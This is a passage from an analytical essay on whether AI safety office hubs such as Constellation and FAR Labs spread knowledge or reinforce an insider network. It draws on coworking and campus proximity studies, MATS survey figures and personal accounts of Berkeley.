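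Mox's members can have that kind of repeated contact with a wider mix of people than in Berkeley. Members include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, who may know things about AI companies that independent researchers don't. However, an alignment researcher at Mox might sit next to someone building a preschool for robots. She would be less likely to pick up the field's fashions from that person, or to learn that somebody had already tried her idea.

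## Did the offices spread knowledge or tighten a network?

People usually choose to sit near those they already work with, so researchers can't tell from an ordinary office whether sitting together led people to work together. Nobody seems to have solved this problem for an AI safety hub. Economists have solved it in two other places, a coworking building for startups and a science campus in Paris, where tenants had little choice of neighbours.

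### Neighbours whom nobody chose

Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, followed 251 startups in one of the largest technology coworking buildings in the United States from August 2014 to January 2017. When a room came free, managers gave it to a startup from a waiting list, so founders couldn't pick their neighbours. The researchers tracked the software behind each startup's website week by week. They counted knowledge as having spread when a startup adopted a tool, such as an error-logging program, that another startup on its floor already used.

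A startup was 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt something from another startup if their rooms were within a 20-metre walk. When the researchers picked the "close" pairs at random, only 2 of 1,000 attempts produced an effect as large as their main estimate. Beyond 20 metres, two startups on the same floor influenced each other no more than two on different floors.

Kitchens and other common areas extended the range of the effect. *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version of the paper, reports a gain of over 4 points for rooms 21 to 30 metres apart with a common area between them. Without one, there was no gain at that distance. Being close also made no difference for tools with few alternatives, presumably because startups don't need a neighbour's advice when they have few products to choose from.

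Startups learned more from neighbours who were unlike them. Being close raised adoption by 3.7 points between firms in different markets, but by only 1.4 points between firms with the same industry or type of customer. Similar firms were more likely to attend the same Friday lunches, but the dissimilar firms that did meet there gained the most.

Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied joint research at the Jussieu campus in Paris. From 1997 the campus had to remove asbestos from its buildings, and a separate agency moved labs around for 17 years, often at short notice. The moves brought 383 pairs of labs into the same building and separated 248. Using 39,527 publications, Catalini found that sharing a building made two labs 3.5 times more likely to write a paper together in a given year. Only 0.4% of pairs did so each year to begin with, so this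 was an increase of about 1.5 percentage points, which took at least two years to appear.

Separation had no significant effect on whether former neighbours worked together. What's New Under the Sun, a newsletter about research on innovation, cites this to argue that people need to be physically close to start a working relationship, but much less so to keep one going.

Catalini thinks the main obstacle had been labs finding out about each other. Sharing a building added about 1.8 points for labs whose papers had few keywords in common, and 0.6 points for labs with similar topics, which could easily be chance. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the larger estimate just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance and the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error.

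### What carries over to a hand-picked office

The coworking building also selected its tenants. Its managers preferred technology startups to service firms and local startups to outsiders, and the only thing founders couldn't choose was where in the building they sat. The findings about distance should therefore apply at least roughly to Constellation or FAR Labs. But neither study compared people inside a building with people who couldn't get in. The results can help an operator decide where to seat people, but they don't show how much the control engineer from the earlier example loses by not having a desk.

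Constellation may already be too large for everyone to benefit from everyone else. In spring 2026 it had 60,000 square feet, about three-fifths the size of the startups' building. If the 20-metre limit holds there, a fellow on one floor would pick up little from people on the others unless they met in a kitchen or at a seminar.

Members of a hub also have more in common than researchers in different sciences do. Many read the same forums and go to the same events, so they would hear about each other's work even if they lived in different cities. If Catalini is right about why proximity helps, sharing an office should help two alignment groups less than it helps an alignment group and, say, the environmental lawyer who came to Constellation to study liability. An operator who mainly picks people who fit in may therefore lose some of the benefit of a shared office.

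Too much variety could also be a problem. Among the startups that went to the lunches, those with moderately varied neighbours were the most likely to raise money. This result is less reliable than the one about distance, because founders chose whether to attend, and sociable founders may be better at raising money anyway.

An office could still be useful to groups that already know each other. Labs with similar topics seemed to write fewer papers together after the moves in Paris separated them, though the drop of about 2 points was not quite significant. If the drop is real, being close helps similar groups keep up joint work they would otherwise let lapse, which mostly benefits insiders.

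The Paris figures are also relevant to Pace's remark that he saw few new collaborations between people without a long shared history. Constellation's 25 or so organisations form 300 possible pairs. At the Paris rate, sharing a building would lead only four or five more of those pairs to publish together each year, and the first papers might take two years, longer than the 20 months the Lightcone Offices were open. Pace would have noticed a project well before it became a paper, so his remark is still some evidence about how well the offices worked. But even an office that worked well might have produced few new collaborations for him to notice in that time.

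Much shorter contact can also encourage collaboration. Catalini cites an experiment at one university in which spending 90 minutes in a room sharing information made scientists 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. If AI safety researchers respond the same way, an evening seminar for strangers could be very good value compared with the $14,000 a year that Lightcone spent on each member.

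### Three kinds of knowledge

The startups were passing on know-how about software. AI safety researchers need technical know-how too, but they also need unpublished results and judgements about which people and research agendas are good.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | How to get it from elsewhere | Value of a shared room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | How to run an interpretability experiment | Papers, courses, remote mentors | Helpful |
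| Unpublished results | Somebody tried this idea in the spring and dropped it | Calls and drafts, once people know each other | High at first, then lower |
| Judgements of agendas | Why one group thinks another's research is useless | Written arguments, if people publish them | Fairly high |
| Judgements of people | Who would be a good colleague | References, test projects | High |

**Technical skill** is the easiest to learn at a distance. In 2024 MATS ran an extension for 36 participants, some in Berkeley, some in London and some remote. About five months later, MATS found that 75% had published something, counting code and forum posts, and 61% were working full time on AI safety. These figures combine all three groups, so the remote participants may have done worse, and all 36 had already done well enough in the main programme to continue. Still, a group spread over at least two countries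 produced a fair amount of research.

Unpublished results are easy to send in a message, but it is harder to know whom to ask and to be someone they will answer. Former neighbours in Paris went on working together, so a limited stay might be enough to solve this, though the labs there had usually been neighbours for much longer than a fellowship lasts. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a newcomer's even shorter stay of two weeks at ARC. The visitor had been curious about ARC's unusually theoretical research since it started in 2021, and four years of published work had evidently not satisfied that curiosity. They went because a physicist, Mike Winer, had invited them. The visit may have spread a lot of knowledge, but the visitor got it through a contact.

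**Judgements of agendas** can be written down, as Habryka's list shows, but a newcomer may not know there is a disagreement to look up. *What’s the theory of change of “Come to the bay over the summer!”?* (2022) is by someone who had planned to become an alignment researcher without realising how much the assumptions of MIRI, ARC and Anthropic differed. Someone who accepts one group's assumptions may have to conclude that another's work is useless. The writer thought they could easily have spent a long time on MIRI's research before deciding that its approach was hopeless. Talking to people in Berkeley seems to have helped the writer, whose case is the closest real one to the control engineer's.

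Judgements of people depend most on being there. The same writer pointed out that meeting someone impressive at one of the offices creates some trust immediately, because anyone there must have passed several filters. This is convenient for the visitor, but the trust comes from other people's decisions rather than the visitor's work. It also makes being refused a place worse, since the person misses out on that trust as well as a desk.

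Written assessments could replace some of this. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and then recommended standardised evaluations by mentors. If employers relied on these, a good researcher in another city would have less need to meet them in person.

### What newcomers gained

MATS, a training programme that several of the hubs have housed, has published the best figures on newcomers, though they describe the programme rather than the offices. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 former participants answered a survey that asked how MATS had helped them.

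| Benefit | Times mentioned |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill was the most common single answer in the survey. MATS's conclusion that connections and validation mattered more depends on adding up the résumé, the connections and the reference, which together account for 75 of the 126 mentions. The survey therefore offers some support for both the knowledge-spreading and the insider hypothesis. None of the answers is specifically about unpublished results, which participants may have counted as skill. Those who replied were also probably more successful and more attached to MATS than those who didn't.

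In an earlier MATS survey, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through the programme. This is better evidence of new working relationships than anything the offices have published. However, 46% said they would still benefit from more such connections, and only 8% thought MATS had made the quality of their publication "much higher".

MATS also reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. Constellation reports about the same figure for Astra, and selection could explain much of both.

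The offices are too small to have trained most of the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field grew from the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. In summer 2022, ES and Vaidehi wrote that about 140 people had access to the Lightcone Offices, although only around 40 came in a given week. Some of those 140 may not be among the estimated 400, but a newcomer without access was clearly missing a large part of the field. In 2025, Constellation and FAR Labs together claimed at least 140 regular users, or about 13% of the field. Most of the 700 added workers probably never had a long-term desk in either place.

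There seem to be no public figures on where AI safety researchers live or where they lived when they were hired, so publications are a rough substitute. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which counts AI safety articles worldwide, ranks Carnegie Mellon University first for highly cited work and places Oxford and the Chinese Academy of Sciences in the top ten. A good deal of respected research therefore comes from places far from Berkeley. But the count probably misses much of what the Berkeley groups write, since they often publish on forums.

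### Visitors, and people who couldn't get in

Personal accounts of Berkeley vary widely. *What’s the theory of change of “Come to the bay over the summer!”?* recommended spending a summer there, but the writer added a long qualification a year later. They had not realised how much their experience depended on their sociable personality and the particular office they could use. They thought that perhaps as many people disliked Berkeley as liked it, and that London, Oxford and Cambridge were good alternatives. The correction is useful because the writer still thought Berkeley was great and had no obvious grudge.

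Replies to the original post were more critical. One reader thought that much of its advice was a guide to social climbing, and that learning Berkeley's manners took time away from useful mathematics. Another worried about people who couldn't travel because they had families to support. A third defended the social ladder because climbing it takes skills that effective altruists value. That may be true for organising events or raising money, but social climbing seems a poor test for finding mathematicians, some of whom are shy.

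In February 2023 another visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people in Berkeley and talked more casually to about 30. *The Seeker's Game* is a set of short anonymised stories based on the experiences of around ten of them. One young safety researcher had come to find mentors and collaborators but avoided asking basic questions for fear that people would think he was stupid and ignore him. By the time the stories were published, he had become less sure of this complaint.

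Another person in the stories met an established professional who invited him to an after-hours office party. He hadn't known such parties existed. There he talked to several leading alignment researchers he hadn't known before and came away with ideas that might help his research. This fits the hypothesis that the offices spread knowledge, but it happened only because he had met an insider by chance. A third newcomer felt that he had finally come home. The author chose some of the stories because they seemed typical and others because they were surprising, so they can't show how common these experiences were.

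Some visitors may also be crediting Berkeley for what they enjoyed about a conference there. *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?* suggests that people who enjoyed a weekend event should find out where the people they talked to live before deciding to move, since many may have flown in too.

No detailed account seems to exist by anyone who applied for a desk and was refused, so most of what is known about the offices comes from people who got in. In 2022, ES and Vaidehi told readers of their guide that applicants for membership were unlikely to get in and might never learn why. They did not share the application link, and Constellation had no application form. Applying had become easier by 2025, when a commenter on the guide could direct visitors to Constellation's fellowship and to an open form at FAR Labs.

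### Did Constellation narrow its members' thinking?

In Paris, labs that moved into the same building gradually cited more of the same papers, even when the papers they wrote together were excluded. After the labs separated, their citations became less similar again. This is the best evidence that offices spread useful knowledge, but the same pattern would appear if neighbours were making each other more alike, so it is also evidence that offices can narrow what people know.

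In an online comment, someone who knew both Constellation and Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) compared how people at each would respond to a visitor's theory of how aliens might build advanced AI. At Constellation, people would chat about it for fifteen minutes over lunch, ask how it helped, and go back to work. At FHI, four people might have spent three hours on it at a whiteboard, and one of them might have offered to draft a paper. The commenter also thought it would have been easier at FHI to start a conversation about whether AI risk was real.

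The commenter called these examples caricatures and hadn't been to Constellation for a while. They weren't sure Constellation should change, because they saw many benefits in concentrating on the most important problems. But they thought it made very new ideas less likely, and they wanted more places like FHI as well.

Someone who worked at Constellation replied that the biggest difference was people's jobs. FHI's researchers could study what they liked, while most people at Constellation have employers who expect other work from them. They added that Constellation might still be the best place in the world to get good answers about the aliens. The first commenter agreed that jobs mattered, but remembered people at FHI who had other duties and still often made time for big questions.

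If jobs explain most of the difference, Constellation could get more open-ended research by admitting more people who choose their own topics, as some of its fellows do. If the culture explains it, those people would soon behave like everyone else, and a separate place would work better. Nobody seems to have checked whether independent visitors choose topics more cautiously after a few months there. The reports of pressure to conform that Omega collected also concern Constellation, but they are about what people felt free to say, not how long they would spend on an odd idea.

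Close-knit groups can also produce new ideas. One writer, praising the research institute Epoch AI, found people's views on advanced AI suspiciously similar and suspected they came from friends and popular posts. The writer wanted more groups with their own assumptions. People in such a group can work out the consequences of an unusual view without defending it from the beginning every time, and a shared space helps them do so. Epoch's researchers, for example, tended to expect advanced AI later than many others did and to think alignment was more likely to succeed. Epoch's director had been a Visiting Fellow at Constellation in 2024, so a stay there evidently doesn't have to make people agree.

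But this argument supports Constellation only as one of many such groups, and much of the field's money and many of its jobs are connected to that one building. Close-knit groups can also become closed to other views themselves. One commenter complained that an Epoch researcher had shown something like disgust at the suggestion that advanced AI might come soon, though someone apparently from Epoch disputed this.

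### Complaints about Berkeley and about the field

Several of the best-known complaints about narrowness are not about the offices. For example, a LessWrong writer argued that the AI safety community in Berkeley had become a political and social bubble whose members hardly ever met conservatives, judges or civil servants. The main evidence was an old discussion of where MIRI might move. By the writer's account, commenters wrote more about ticks and walkability than about political variety in about 160 comments. The writer thought the field was losing allies as a result, since it should be easy to get people who distrust unaccountable power worried about a very powerful AI.

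This is a fair point about Berkeley, but it concerns political influence more than research. Closing an office wouldn't change who lives in the city. An office might even help a little by bringing in outsiders, as Constellation does when it briefs senior decision-makers.

*Reflections on bay area visit* deals more directly with research, though it too describes the community in general. The visitor found that people made important decisions at lunches and parties, and treated some members like the popular kids at school. The visitor also found prominent researchers' beliefs less well founded than expected, and thought that keeping communities in different places helped people think independently. That fits how the separated labs in Paris drifted apart, and it is one reason to want hubs in several cities. One person in *The Seeker's Game* had stopped bringing up consciousness and moral philosophy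 at Berkeley parties because people gave him odd looks, which suggests some pressure outside the offices too.

Others criticize AI safety as a whole for being insular. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a survey of 17 prominent people in the field, whose main criticisms of it included "being too insular". The article mostly uses insularity to mean neglecting the public. Anton Leicht, a commentator quoted in it, opposes building a popular movement because he thinks it might stop focusing on the most extreme risks and damage the field's reputation for expertise. Neither the article's argument nor Leicht's depends on who shares an office in Berkeley.

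Transformer's earlier article on insularity, about researchers' distance from academia, drew mixed replies from readers. One thought the criticism was a few years out of date. This reader said recruitment had once concentrated on rationalists and effective altruists, but the training organisation BlueDot Impact now advertised on LinkedIn, and companies, governments, universities and nonprofits were all doing safety research. Another said most MATS participants published at a main academic conference. But a reader who ran a safety programme agreed with the article, and thought people were in such a hurry to make progress within existing approaches that they did not check their assumptions.

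Fellowships seem to admit many newcomers. Across nine of them, including MATS, only 12.4% of participants had previously done another AI safety fellowship. MATS received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers. A language model did the first screening and graded many applications on research and technical skill, so an applicant could get through the early stages without knowing anyone. Mentors then ranked the remaining applicants. They may well prefer people who already find their agenda promising, so a programme could be full of newcomers and still bring in few new opinions.
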